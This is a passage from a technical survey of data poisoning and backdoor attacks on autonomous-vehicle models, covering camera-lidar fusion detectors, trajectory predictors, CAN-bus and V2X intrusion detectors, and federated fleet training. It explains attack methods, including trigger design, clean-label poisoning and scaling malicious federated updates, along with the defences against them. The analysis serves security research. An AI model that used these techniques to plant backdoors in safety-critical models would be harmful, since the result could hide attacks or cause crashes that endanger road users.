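A backdoor that caused a crash would also be hard to trace. Investigators often need the manufacturer's help to read the recorded data, and the design of the system may be a trade secret. To prove poisoning, they would have to run the model on the same scene with and without the suspicious object, then search the training set for examples that contain it. After federated training, those examples would be stored across thousands of cars, and newer recordings might have replaced them.

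## Poisoning models that combine sensors

A car with a camera and a lidar records most objects with both sensors, so clean lidar scans might protect a detector whose camera images someone has poisoned. That depends largely on whether the two sensors' models are trained together or separately.

### A linear example

Suppose a detector gives each road scene the score

s = a·C + b·L + v·T

Here C is 1 if the camera image shows a car, L is 1 if the lidar scan shows one, and T is 1 if the image contains the attacker's trigger. Training adjusts the weights a, b and v to minimise the average squared error, with a target of 1 for a car and 0 for an empty road. If all weights start at zero, training on clean data raises a and b together until each reaches 0.5.

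The attacker now adds the trigger to the images of some cars and labels those scenes "empty road", but leaves the lidar scans unchanged. Ordinary cars require a + b = 1, and cars with the trigger require a + b + v = 0. The weights a = b = 0.5 and v = −1 satisfy both. The lidar scan of a car with the trigger still adds 0.5 to the score, but the trigger subtracts 1, which cancels the evidence from both sensors. The malicious association is entirely in v, the weight on the trigger in the camera image, because only the trigger distinguishes the poisoned scenes from the clean ones.

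The result is different if each sensor has its own detector and the two train separately on the same labels. The camera detector learns the backdoor and gives a car with the trigger a score of 0. The trigger does not appear in the lidar data. If 15% of the cars have the wrong label, the lidar detector's best fit gives every car the average label, 0.85, so it still reports the car. In the reverse attack, the trigger makes the camera detector report a car on an empty road. The camera score is then 1 and the lidar score is 0.15, assuming the lidar model includes a constant term.

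What the car does next depends on how it combines the scores. The table counts a score of at least 0.5 as a detection.

| Rule | Trigger hides a real car (camera 0, lidar 0.85) | Trigger creates a false car (camera 1, lidar 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Both sensors must agree | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Average of the two scores | Succeeds (0.425) | Succeeds (0.575) |
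| Two of three, with a clean radar detector | Blocked | Blocked |

None of the two-sensor rules stops both attacks. Accepting either sensor's detection keeps the hidden car visible, but it also makes the automated vehicle brake for every false echo. The two-of-three vote needs a radar that can reliably detect the object and whose training data has not been poisoned.

Research papers often use "late fusion" for a design that offers less protection than such a vote. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) uses the term for a model in which separate encoders turn each sensor's data into features, and the encoders' outputs are joined at the end. If the whole network trains on one set of labels, it can learn to let a camera trigger override the lidar, as in the linear example. Early fusion gives a trigger more ways to act, because one sensor's input can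 affect the features computed from the other's. *Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* (2022) shows with linear layers that late fusion lacks the weights that allow this.

Training a model on several sensors together can also leave the clean sensor's encoder weak. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) tested this on video clips with one encoder for colour images and one for motion between frames. Across five training methods, the image encoder's accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 75.7%, while the motion encoder's ranged from 7.7% to 65.0%. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) split a large picture dataset into three artificial modalities, one of which had nearly all the data. That modality's encoder reached 2.6% accuracy inside the fused network, compared with 74.4% for a network trained on the modality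 alone, probably because the fused network reached zero training error before any encoder had learned useful features. Neither study used driving data, but a lidar encoder with the same problem could do little to correct a poisoned camera.

### Poisoned images, clean lidar

In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data of three detectors that combine camera and lidar, without changing the lidar scans. They altered 15% of the KITTI training data by adding a trigger to the camera images and shrinking the boxes in the labels. The attacker in their scenario knows nothing about the detector and does not control its training.

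The BadFusion paper first tests three existing attacks, two of them designed for camera-only detectors. These often failed because the detectors use image features only where the sparse lidar points land. Most of a small trigger therefore never reaches the part of the model that draws the boxes, and the portion that does changes from scene to scene. BadFusion uses a trigger designed to survive this step. The success rate here is the share of attacked cars whose boxes the backdoor shrinks.

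| Detector | Success of earlier attacks | Success of BadFusion | Precision on normal data: unpoisoned | Earlier attacks | BadFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 39 to 49% | 95.3% | 93.8 | 18.9 to 65.0 | 88.7 |
| Focals Conv-F | 5 to 8% | 90.5% | 94.8 | 93.8 to 96.4 | 95.1 |
| EPNet | 6%, 92% and 95% | 92.4% | 94.4 | 94.5 to 95.4 | 95.7 |

Focals Conv-F resisted all three earlier attacks. On MVX-Net, the attacks made the detector draw small boxes whether or not the trigger was present, which an ordinary test would reveal, so they did not create a hidden backdoor. EPNet gave little protection against two of the attacks. It blends in image features from around each lidar point, so parts of the trigger with no lidar point on them can still affect the result. Fusion therefore protected some detectors from the earlier attacks, but not from the one designed to target fusion.

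Chaturvedi and colleagues digitally inserted the triggers into existing images and tested only cars that KITTI rates as easy to detect. The attack was also sensitive to which training examples they poisoned. With two other selections, its success on MVX-Net fell to 87% and 61%, and the selection that gave 61% also reduced precision on normal data to 40. Their poisoning rate of 15% is also high compared with the 0.5% that Parsons and Li used.

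### Poisoned lidar, clean images

In the MOBA study, Chaturvedi and colleagues, largely the same team, tested the reverse case on MVX-Net. They added the trigger to the lidar scans and left the training images clean, using the same poisoning rate and test recordings as for the lidar-only detectors. The attack succeeded in 95.91% of cases, compared with an average of 92.7% for the three lidar-only detectors, so the clean camera images gave no visible protection.

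Tests at lower poisoning rates are harder to interpret. MVX-Net is a multimodal version of VoxelNet, so the two make a natural pair.

| Share of training data poisoned | VoxelNet, lidar only | MVX-Net, camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 69% |
| 15% | 93.87% | 95.91% |

The gap at 10% almost disappears at 5% and reverses at 15%, so it may not mean that the camera helps when poisoned examples are scarcer. Each result probably comes from only about 50 test cases, so some of the variation may be chance.

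For comparison, the researchers re-implemented BadFusion, which succeeded in 63.26% of cases. They added a lidar trigger to what had been a camera-only attack and tested it on real recordings, which it was not designed for, so the result does not show that lidar is an easier target than the camera. The difference between 63% and 96% may mainly reflect how well each attack simulated the real object's lidar echoes.

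Making cars disappear from MVX-Net's output was harder than shrinking their bounding boxes, and it worked in 58.33% of cases. Average precision nevertheless fell by 99.77%. If the detector still reported about four cars in ten, most of their boxes must have been too inaccurate to count as correct detections.

### When both inputs carry a trigger

The linear example suggests that poisoning a second sensor does not make a backdoor stronger. Suppose the camera trigger produces a signal of strength 3, the lidar trigger produces one of strength 1, and the two always appear together. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the camera weight grows three times as fast as the lidar weight. The camera's contribution, its weight times its signal, is therefore nine times as large. Learning stops when the two contributions add up to the target and the error reaches zero. At that point,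 90% of the effect comes from the camera. If the camera signal were ten times as strong as the lidar signal, the share would be 99%.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, found a similar imbalance in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Their model edits a picture according to a written instruction. They planted one trigger in the picture and another in the text, using photographs of faces, and measured how far each moved the output towards the attacker's chosen image. For the picture trigger, the measure is

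φ(picture) = ½·[v(picture) − v(none)] + ½·[v(both) − v(text)]

where v is the similarity of the output to the attacker's image minus its similarity to the correct one, for each combination of triggers. The measure averages the effect of adding the picture trigger to a clean input and to one that already has the text trigger.

Across 18 combinations of triggers, poisoning methods and poisoning rates, the text trigger scored between 0.74 and 1.00 and the picture trigger between 0.004 and 0.14. The combined effect of both triggers was always slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers call this backdoor modality collapse. When they poisoned only pictures, the picture trigger succeeded in 61 to 78% of cases, so the trigger itself was not faulty.

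The linear model explains only part of this result. In half of the settings, some training examples carried only the picture trigger. A linear model would have learned from those examples, but the diffusion model hardly responded to the picture trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that text gives training a stronger and more consistent signal, and that the model discards fine picture details when it fits both inputs into a shared representation. They did not test these explanations separately.

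The finding does not predict which sensor would dominate in a car. A short text and a picture differ far more than a camera image and a lidar scan of the same street, and drawing a face is a different task from locating a cyclist. BadFusion and MOBA show that an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning only the camera data or only the lidar data. The method is most likely to carry over, because researchers cannot tell from a high success rate with both triggers present which input is responsible. A developer who removes suspicious patterns only from the lidar data could leave a camera backdoor intact.

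Even with collapse, a backdoor may also not stay confined to one input. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) planted a backdoor through one type of input, then adjusted inputs of other types until their internal representations were close to it. The study describes this step as a precondition for an attack and did not involve driving.

### Attacks on a finished model

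Most security research on sensor fusion concerns models trained on clean data. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who knows the whole system and shapes an object so that neither the camera nor the lidar detects it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the fusion methods of two open-source driving systems. In a simulator, a car hit the object in all 100 runs and never hit a normal object of the same kind.

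Cao and colleagues tried to deceive both sensors because an unattacked one could in principle correct the result. Poisoning removes that safeguard because the model learns during training to override the clean sensor. Retraining on trusted data may weaken a backdoor, but it gives no particular protection against an object that neither sensor registers.

Khan and colleagues describe fusion as a target in its own right. Their review covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Seven of these involve attacks on fused systems, three of them through a single sensor. Sixteen of the 48 propose fusion as a defence, mostly without testing whether it would stop the attack in question. Each of the review's three data-poisoning studies concerns a single sensor, and BadFusion is not among the 48.

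In their own simulation, Khan and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into a camera image and matching points into the lidar scan. The detector reported the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car in the same scene with 0.43. They give one example and no success rate. The detector was a version of PointPillars, which MOBA treats as lidar-only, and they do not explain how their version used the image. The result shows that consistent false data can produce a confident detection, but not how much the camera contributed.

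### Comparing the sensors before training

A developer who collects recordings centrally can check each label against each sensor separately. In BadFusion, for example, a lidar-only detector would find a full-sized car where the label has a much smaller box. A box with half the car's length, width and height has an eighth of its volume, so the overlap score is at most 0.125, below a typical threshold of 0.5. The lidar detector could be useful even if it had trained on the same wrong labels, because it could not learn the camera trigger. Against MOBA, the developer would need a camera-only detector. The developer does not know in advance which sensor an attacker has poisoned, so the labels have to be checked against both.

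Neither study tested using the lidar data to check the labels. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested BadFusion against added image noise, image compression and a form of retraining, and the attack still succeeded in 93 to 95% of cases.

The main difficulty is that fog, a camera knocked out of position or a late time stamp can make camera and lidar disagree without any attack. Suppose a check for disagreement flags 95% of poisoned examples and 5% of clean ones. If 1,500 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, it flags 1,425 of them and 425 clean ones, so 77% of the flagged examples are poisoned. If only 50 are poisoned, it flags about 48 of them and 498 clean ones, so 91% of the flagged examples are false alarms. Deleting every flagged example would remove many of the fog and night recordings that the detector most needs, so people would have to review them.

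Comparing sensors would miss some attacks. In clean-label poisoning the label is correct, so both sensors agree with it. A real object used as a trigger appears in both the image and the lidar scan. Comparing sensors also cannot expose a wrong label when one sensor's labels came from the other, as radar labels often come from lidar. In a federated fleet, the comparison would have to run inside each car, under the owner's control.

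### Fleets with different sensors

Cars without a lidar can train only the camera part of a model that combines camera and lidar data. Chellapandi and colleagues note that the resolution and sampling rate of the data also vary across a fleet. Borazjani and colleagues propose that vehicles fine-tune a shared model module by module.

Suppose all 100 vehicles in a fleet have cameras, 10 also have lidar, and an attacker controls 2 of those 10. The attacker controls 2% of the fleet but sends 20% of the updates to the part of the model that processes lidar. If each honest car would raise a parameter by 0.1 and each compromised car sends −0.4, the average change to a camera parameter is (98 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.4)/100 = 0.09, close to the honest value. For a lidar parameter it is (8 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.4)/10 = 0, so the two compromised cars cancel the honest updates. Dividing by 100 and counting the cars without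 lidar as zero does not fix this, because it shrinks the honest and malicious updates by the same factor.

Random selection makes this worse in some rounds. If the server picks 20 of the 100 cars each round, then in about 6% of rounds the only lidar cars it picks are compromised, and they alone determine the update to the lidar part. The attackers' share of that update is then much larger than the 2% that a robust aggregation rule for the whole fleet would be set up to handle.

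If cars without lidar also train the layers that combine the sensors, with zeros in place of the missing data, 90% of the examples teach the model to detect cars from the camera alone. In the linear example, the weights become a = 1 and b = 0, so the lidar contributes nothing even in the ten cars that have one. Real detectors would give the lidar some weight, because it finds objects that the camera misses, but training would still favour the camera. The manufacturer could let only the ten lidar cars train these layers, but the attacker would then also supply 20% of the updates to them.

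In *Communication-Efficient and Robust Multi-Modal Federated Learning via Latent-Space Consensus* (2026), clients with different sensors and models exchange compact statistics about each class of object instead of model parameters. This could let the lidar cars learn from more partners, but a compromised car without lidar could then affect them too.

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a driving model that combines sensors and is trained by a federated fleet. The closest work concerns images and text. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, describes an attack called BAGEL in which malicious clients plant a backdoor in a shared encoder through their updates. In *BadPromptFL* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked a federated image classifier built on a model that matches pictures with text. The clients trained only a small set of extra inputs,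 called a prompt, while the large model stayed fixed. When the clients' data were similar, the trigger made the classifier choose the attacker's class in 63 to 97% of cases across eight datasets, and accuracy on normal images stayed within two percentage points of the unattacked version's.

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 10 to 40%, and in most cases the attack's success rate approached 100% once the share passed 20%. The attacker in the example above controls that share of the cars that train the lidar part, but only 2% of the fleet. The comparison is loose because a prompt has far fewer parameters than a lidar encoder. All of Zhang and colleagues' clients held both pictures and text, so they did not test a fleet in which only a few cars train one part of the model.

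## Poisoned position, CAN bus and safety-message data

Developers also train models for vehicles on numerical time series: the paths of nearby vehicles, CAN bus traffic and the safety messages that other vehicles broadcast. A backdoor forms in the same way as it does with images, but attackers and defenders work under different conditions.

### How these records differ from images

One colour frame from the MUSES camera contains 6.2 million numbers. In the studies below, a CAN message has 12, a safety message has 22, and a vehicle's recent path is a few positions. An attacker can hide a change to an image by spreading it over thousands of pixels, but in a safety message the attacker has to change a few numbers a lot or use values that already occur in ordinary records.

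The laws of motion link a car's reported positions and speeds, so plausibility checks can catch some false values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) lists several kinds of false message, including constant positions, random positions and random speeds, which contradict the car's other reports. Another kind shifts the true position by a fixed distance. The false position then moves exactly as the car does and agrees with the reported speed, so a detector needs outside evidence, such as the direction the radio signal came from.

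In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) consider this structure, the smaller datasets and the simpler features to be advantages for the defender. The labels favour the attacker, because nobody can tell by eye whether 22 numbers come from an attack, whereas anyone can see that a picture labelled "truck" shows a car. Researchers know the labels because they insert or simulate the attacks themselves, but on the road, software has to label the data, and that software is often an existing detector.

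### Trajectory predictors

A trajectory predictor, which also uses a map of the road, outputs positions rather than classes, so a successful attack is harder to define, as *DTP-Attack* (2026) points out. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, count an attack as successful if the poisoned model's error exceeds an unpoisoned model's error on the same scene by more than one metre. They base this threshold on the width of the road, since an urban lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a car 1.7 metres, which leaves one metre on each side.

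The attacker alters 5% of the training scenes. In each one, the attacker changes a nearby car's past path, within the limits of what a car can drive, and adds a false future path. The attacker also bends the map's lanes to keep the false path on the road, so a reviewer who plots the scene sees a car that keeps to its lane. Across six models and two public datasets, the attack succeeded in 74 to 93% of cases, although the attacker did not know the design of the model under attack.

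Pourkeshavarz and colleagues ran an unpoisoned model on the same altered scenes, so they can separate the effect of training from that of the trigger, which the lidar studies mostly could not do. On ordinary scenes, the attack raised one model's average error only from 0.66 to 0.75 metres in the best case for the attacker, but in the worst case it raised another model's from 0.95 to 2.09 metres, which ordinary testing would reveal. A defence that limits unusual gradients and adds noise to them barely helped, lowering the attack's success rate from 91 to 89% on one model and from 79 to 74% on another. Comparing the lanes in each scene with a trusted map of the street might work better, but they did not test this.

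Messaoud and colleagues also poisoned 5% of the scenes, using a manoeuvre by another vehicle as the trigger. The trigger raised the model's average error from 3.5 to 6.7 metres, even when the other vehicle was behind the car whose path the model was predicting. Triggers based only on a vehicle's position worked less well, probably because vehicles often occupy the same position in ordinary traffic.

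One of Messaoud and colleagues' defences checks whether predicted paths leave the road. With 10% of the scenes poisoned, the share that did rose from 5% to 9% when the attacker's false path was a turn, but stayed below 5% when it was sudden braking. Another defence groups similar paths into clusters and has a person inspect a few from each. With 5% of the scenes poisoned, a reviewer would need to look at fewer than 200 of 9,041 scenes for a 99% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A random sample would need only 90, because 0.95 to the power of 90 is just under 0.01. Clusters may still help a reviewer notice a recurring odd manoeuvre. Both ways of sampling require the reviewer to recognise a poisoned scene, which Messaoud and colleagues assume.

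Later studies attack models that choose the car's actions or, like *BadDreamer* (2026), models that predict future video. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) found that a driving policy poisoned to react to a manoeuvre by two cars also reacted when only one car performed it. These unintended reactions could help testers find a backdoor, but the attacker can suppress them by adding training examples.

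### Intrusion detectors on the CAN bus

Some intrusion detectors learn from messages labelled as normal or as attacks, while others learn only from normal traffic. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (Digregorio, Cainazzo and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal traffic, the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar traffic badly, and a large error raises an alarm. An attacker can poison this kind of detector without changing any labels, by sending attack messages while the car records its "normal" traffic, so that the network learns to reconstruct them too. Another type of detector recognises each control unit by the voltage of its signals, and *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) describes an attack that corrupts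 the training data for this type of detector.

*Robust Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicle Networks* (Uddin, Nayeem and Bhuiyan, 2026) measured the effect of poisoning on a detector that learns from labels, using a simulated fleet of ten vehicles with 20,000 messages each. The score, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found. F1 was about 0.91 without poisoning, but fell to 0.69 under federated averaging when four of the vehicles swapped the labels "normal" and "attack". This is little better than the score of about 0.65 that a detector would get by raising an alarm at every message, since about 49% of the messages in the dataset are attacks.

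In the backdoor test, the four vehicles poisoned a fifth of their training examples, or 8% of the fleet's total. The trained model then classified more than 95% of messages with the trigger as normal, while its F1 score on ordinary traffic stayed high. With Multi-Krum, an aggregation rule that leaves out outlying updates, only 4% passed as normal. The trigger alone therefore does not make a message look normal, so the errors come from the poisoned training.

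Four vehicles in ten is a far larger share than an attacker could easily control in a real fleet. The simulated vehicles also differed only in their proportion of attack messages, while Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real fleets include different models with different CAN identifiers. Unrealistic tests are common in this field. *SoK: Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Vehicular Networks* (Shahsavari, Nourmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 60 publications and repeatedly found artificially similar data across clients, trivial benchmarks and weak tests against attackers. The attacker's choice of labels can also matter. *Adapt-LFA* chooses which labels to flip by their effect on the model, and lowered accuracy by 10% and 13% for two kinds of network.

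### Detectors of false safety messages

A safety message with a valid signature can still be false, so vehicles also need software that checks the content. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, call this misbehaviour detection. It compares messages with knowledge of physical processes so that the network can revoke the credentials of vehicles that send false messages. A later extension of their simulated dataset adds faulty sensors and more kinds of attack.

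An overlapping team, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, used this extension in three poisoning studies. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) used 64,779 messages from a simulated morning rush hour with 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data. The only attack was flooding, in which a vehicle sends messages at a very high rate, so results on these data show little about false positions.

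When each vehicle trained alone, the detector's average accuracy was 68%. Exchanging models directly with neighbouring vehicles raised it to 80%. Flipping all the labels in 25 vehicles reduced it to 74%, and flipping them in 70 vehicles reduced it to 53%, about as good as guessing. The damage also spread to vehicles several exchanges away.

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack on a detector of malicious messages. When one vehicle trained alone, the share of malicious messages with the trigger that passed as benign was 1.5% before poisoning, 83% with 3% of the examples poisoned and 94% with 10%. The unpoisoned detector missed 27% of malicious messages without the trigger, so the trigger made attacks easier to spot until the detector was trained on poisoned examples.

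The fleet was much harder to poison. The share was just over 20% with 10 vehicles under attack and reached 90% only with 70.

They also tested two filters. The first sorts examples into two clusters and flags those labelled "benign" that lie closer to the malicious cluster. It found 78% of the examples with flipped labels but also flagged 27% of the others. In their test set of 1,582 examples, 443 of which were poisoned, that comes to about 346 correct flags and 308 false ones. The second removes values far from the median. It improved the detection of backdoored messages by 39% on average, but it examined only the two features that the attack had altered, and a defender would not normally know which features those were.

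### A clean-label attack on a decentralised fleet

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, October 2026) presents an attack on the same dataset that leaves every label unchanged. Vehicles again train on their own messages, which have up to 22 features each, and average their models with those of their neighbours. In each compromised vehicle, the attacker picks 10% of the benign examples and overwrites their most informative features with extreme values typical of malicious messages.

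The attack works because few genuine examples have such extreme values. Suppose a vehicle holds 300 benign and 300 malicious examples, and only six of the malicious ones lie at the extreme. The attacker adds 30 altered benign examples there. Now 30 of the 36 examples in that region are labelled "benign", so the detector makes fewer training errors by treating such messages as harmless. The data outside that region hardly change.

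Sagduyu and colleagues tested this by writing the same values into malicious messages and measuring the share that the detector accepted as benign. Without a defence, this attack success rate rose markedly as they compromised more vehicles, while accuracy on unaltered messages stayed nearly constant.

They describe their test as free of explicit triggers, but the fixed values serve much the same purpose, since the attacker needs them in a later message to get it accepted. Setting those values may be hard in practice because the receiving vehicle measures some of the 22 features, such as the signal's direction and the number of messages received, rather than the sender choosing them. The researchers edited the features directly, one by one, which can also produce combinations that no real car could generate, and a plausibility check might catch those.

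"Clean label" also means less here than it does for images, because a poisoned image still shows what its label says. When an attacker gives a benign message the values of a malicious one, the message is benign only in origin. The defence in the same study uses this by changing the message's label.

### The suspicion score

Before training, each vehicle calculates a suspicion score for every example labelled "benign". The score is a weighted sum of five parts.

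| Part | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How much closer the values are to typical malicious messages than to typical benign ones | 1.75 |
| Extreme values | How many features reach the top of the range for malicious messages | 1.25 |
| Duplicates | How many nearly identical examples there are with the label "benign" | 0.75 |
| Model loss | How strongly the current model disagrees with the label | 0.5 |
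| Neighbours | The share of the 11 most similar examples with the label "malicious" | 0.5 |

The distance part accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose one feature averages 10 in benign messages, with a standard deviation of 2, and 30 in malicious ones, with a standard deviation of 10. A value of 28 is nine standard deviations from the benign average and 0.2 from the malicious one. The squared distances are 81 and 0.04, so this feature adds their difference, almost 81, to the distance part.

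The software then flags examples whose total lies at least 2.25 standard deviations above the average. It relabels the most suspicious as malicious, up to a set limit, and may discard others. The attacker's relabelled examples then help train the detector to reject the extreme values. In the experiments, attack success stayed low and accuracy on ordinary messages did not fall.

This result depends on how closely the defence fits the attack. The attacker writes the same fixed values into every poisoned example, and one part of the defence checks for duplicates. Another part checks for extreme values, using the same kind of statistic that the attacker uses to choose the values. Sagduyu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, for instance by varying the values. Adapting might also weaken the attack, but the size of that effect would have to be tested.

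A second weakness is that the threshold depends on the average and standard deviation of the scores, so the software can miss poisoned examples when there are many of them. As a simplified case, suppose all poisoned examples have the same high score and all the others have the same low score. If a fraction p of the examples is poisoned, the poisoned ones lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the average. This is 3 when 10% are poisoned, and the software flags them all, but it falls to 2 when 20% are poisoned, and the software flags none. A fixed threshold set on trusted data would not have this problem.

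Like other checks inside the vehicle, the defence cannot stop an owner who controls the software. Genuine messages can also be unusual, such as those from a crowded junction or an emergency. If the software relabels them as malicious, the detector may later reject real warnings.

### A game between attacker and defender

Defending takes computing time and attacking takes effort, so Sagduyu and colleagues use a game to study when each is worthwhile. The attacker chooses whether to attack and the defender whether to defend, each without knowing the other's choice. The attacker's payoff is the attack's success rate minus the cost of attacking. The defender's payoff is the negative of that success rate, minus the cost of defending if it defends.

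For illustration, suppose that attacks succeed 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it, that an attack costs 0.5, and that the defence costs 0.15. The payoffs are then as follows.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defender defends | Defender −0.35, attacker −0.3 | Defender −0.15, attacker 0 |
| Defender does not defend | Defender −0.8, attacker 0.3 | Both 0 |

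No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender never defends, attacking pays. Once the attacker attacks, defending pays. Once the defender defends, attacking makes a loss and the attacker stops, and then the defence is a waste of money. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

attack probability = defence cost / reduction in success = 0.15 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25

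defence probability = (undefended success − attack cost) / reduction in success = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.5

With these probabilities, the attacker gains nothing on average and the defender loses 0.2 whether defending or not.

The attack probability depends on the defender's cost rather than the attacker's. Lowering the cost of defence from 0.15 to 0.06 would reduce the attack probability from 0.25 to 0.1. Raising the cost of an attack from 0.5 to 0.65 instead would leave the attack probability at 0.25 and lower the defence probability to 0.25.

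A manufacturer can do better than this equilibrium by publicly committing to run the defence on every car at all times. Attackers who know this would gain 0.2 from an attack that takes 0.5 to carry out, so they don't attack. The manufacturer then loses 0.15 instead of 0.2. Such a commitment is realistic because the manufacturer installs the defence software, but the game does not include it because both sides choose at the same time.

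The model also measures computation and the harm of a missed attack in the same units, although a missed attack could cause a crash. It fixes the number of compromised vehicles, so the attacker cannot choose to compromise more. Neither side can improve its method, and both know the success rates in advance. The model covers only one decision, whereas a fleet trains for many rounds, during which a defender could trace and exclude a compromised vehicle. The defender's payoff ignores false alarms because accuracy in the experiments was similar with and without the defence.

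### How a poisoned detector hides later attacks

A poisoned object detector causes harm directly when it misses a cyclist, but a poisoned intrusion detector has no visible effect until someone sends an attack that it lets through. Even then it raises no alarm to investigate, and the log looks the same as on a day without attacks.

Average accuracy conceals the problem because attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 messages are malicious, a detector that misses all of them is still 99.9% accurate. The manufacturer can test each new version on stored recordings of known attacks, which would reveal a general loss of sensitivity but not a backdoor, because those recordings lack the trigger.

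The error can also reinforce itself. If the detector labels the car's new records, every attack it misses enters the next training set as a benign example, without any further poisoning by the attacker. The error can affect other models too, for example if a manufacturer uses the detector to remove false positions from the data for a trajectory predictor.

A connected vehicle sends safety messages 100 milliseconds apart, which leaves little time for a second check on the road. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes that software in the car decide within 10 milliseconds whether to accept a message, drop it, quarantine it or pass it to a roadside unit to check. The design is untested. It passes on messages when the car's software is uncertain, but poisoned training data can make a detector confident that a malicious message is harmless, and the car would then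 accept the message without a second check.

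## How a few vehicles can change the fleet's model

All vehicles in the fleet receive the same model, so a compromised car can affect cars that never recorded a false reading. Its effect depends on how the server combines the updates and how often it picks that car to contribute one.

### One vehicle among twenty

Suppose 20 vehicles have equal weight in federated averaging, and 19 honest ones would each raise a parameter by 0.1. An attacker controls the remaining vehicle and wants the parameter to fall by 0.4. If that vehicle sends −0.4, the average change is

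(19 × 0.1 − 0.4)/20 = 0.075

The parameter still rises almost as much as it would in a fleet without an attacker, because the attacker's update counts for only one twentieth of the result.

However, the attacker also controls the software that sends the update, and can enlarge it. If the vehicle sends −9.9, the average change is

(19 × 0.1 − 9.9)/20 = −0.4

which is the change the attacker wanted. In general, if K vehicles have equal weight, the honest ones send h and the attacker wants a change of t, the required update is K·t − (K − 1)·h. A larger fleet only forces the attacker to send a larger number.

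Clipping stops this by limiting the length of an update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. If the length exceeds the limit, the server shrinks all the changes by the same factor. With a limit of 0.2 in the one-parameter example, −9.9 becomes −0.2 and the average change is (1.9 − 0.2)/20 = 0.085.

Clipping does not change an update's direction, so the attacker can still push the model a little in every round. Whether these pushes add up depends on the honest vehicles' data. In the simplified classifier from the account of backdoors, a pedestrian with the trigger is classified as a "car" once the trigger's weight v exceeds 4, and a v of 8 best fits the attacker's data. Suppose local training moves v halfway to the value that best fits the local data. The honest vehicles' data do not contain the trigger, so their training does not change v, and after averaging,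 v moves one fortieth of the remaining distance to 8 each round. It passes 4 after 28 rounds and reaches 7.4 after 100.

Honest cars can dilute label flipping more easily when it has no trigger. Here, v is a shift in the scores of all pedestrians, and the honest cars' correctly labelled pedestrians pull it back towards 0. With one attacker among the 20 cars, v settles where 8 − v = 19·v, at 0.4. With five attackers it settles at 2, and the classifier still recognises pedestrians. But if only five of the 15 honest cars have any pedestrians in their data, v settles at 4, which puts pedestrians on the classifier's decision boundary.

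### How often the server picks a compromised car

In a large fleet, the server trains with a small random sample of vehicles in each round. If an attacker controls 1% of the fleet and the server draws 100 vehicles, the chance that none is compromised is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The other 63% of rounds include at least one compromised vehicle. The average round includes one, but about 8% of rounds include three or more.

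If an attacker controls 0.1% of the fleet, about one training round in ten includes a compromised vehicle. Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, found on general datasets that even this share can be enough to backdoor a model if the attacker persists for many rounds. In a fleet of a million cars, 0.1% is 1,000 cars. Owners tampering with their own cars are unlikely to reach that number, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in the cars' shared software could.

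### Rules that discount unusual updates

Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average of vehicles' updates with a calculation that limits the effect of abnormal ones. If five vehicles propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10 to one parameter, the plain mean is 2.8, more than twice any of the first four values.

The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops the same number from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.03. The median takes the middle value, 1.0. The server does either calculation separately for each parameter.

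Krum compares whole updates. For each one, the server adds up the distances to its nearest neighbours, then adopts the single update with the smallest total. With two neighbours, a value of 1.0 has a total of 0.1 and the value of 10 has a total of 17.9, so Krum picks 1.0. The server uses the other four vehicles' updates only for comparison in that round.

FLTrust needs a small trusted dataset on the server. The server trains on it to produce a reference update, then weights each vehicle's update by how closely its direction matches the reference. In a model with two parameters, if the reference is (1, 0), an update of (0.8, 0.6) gets a weight of 0.8, and an update of (−1, 0), which points the opposite way, gets zero. FLTrust also rescales every update to the length of the reference, so enlarging an update doesn't increase its influence.

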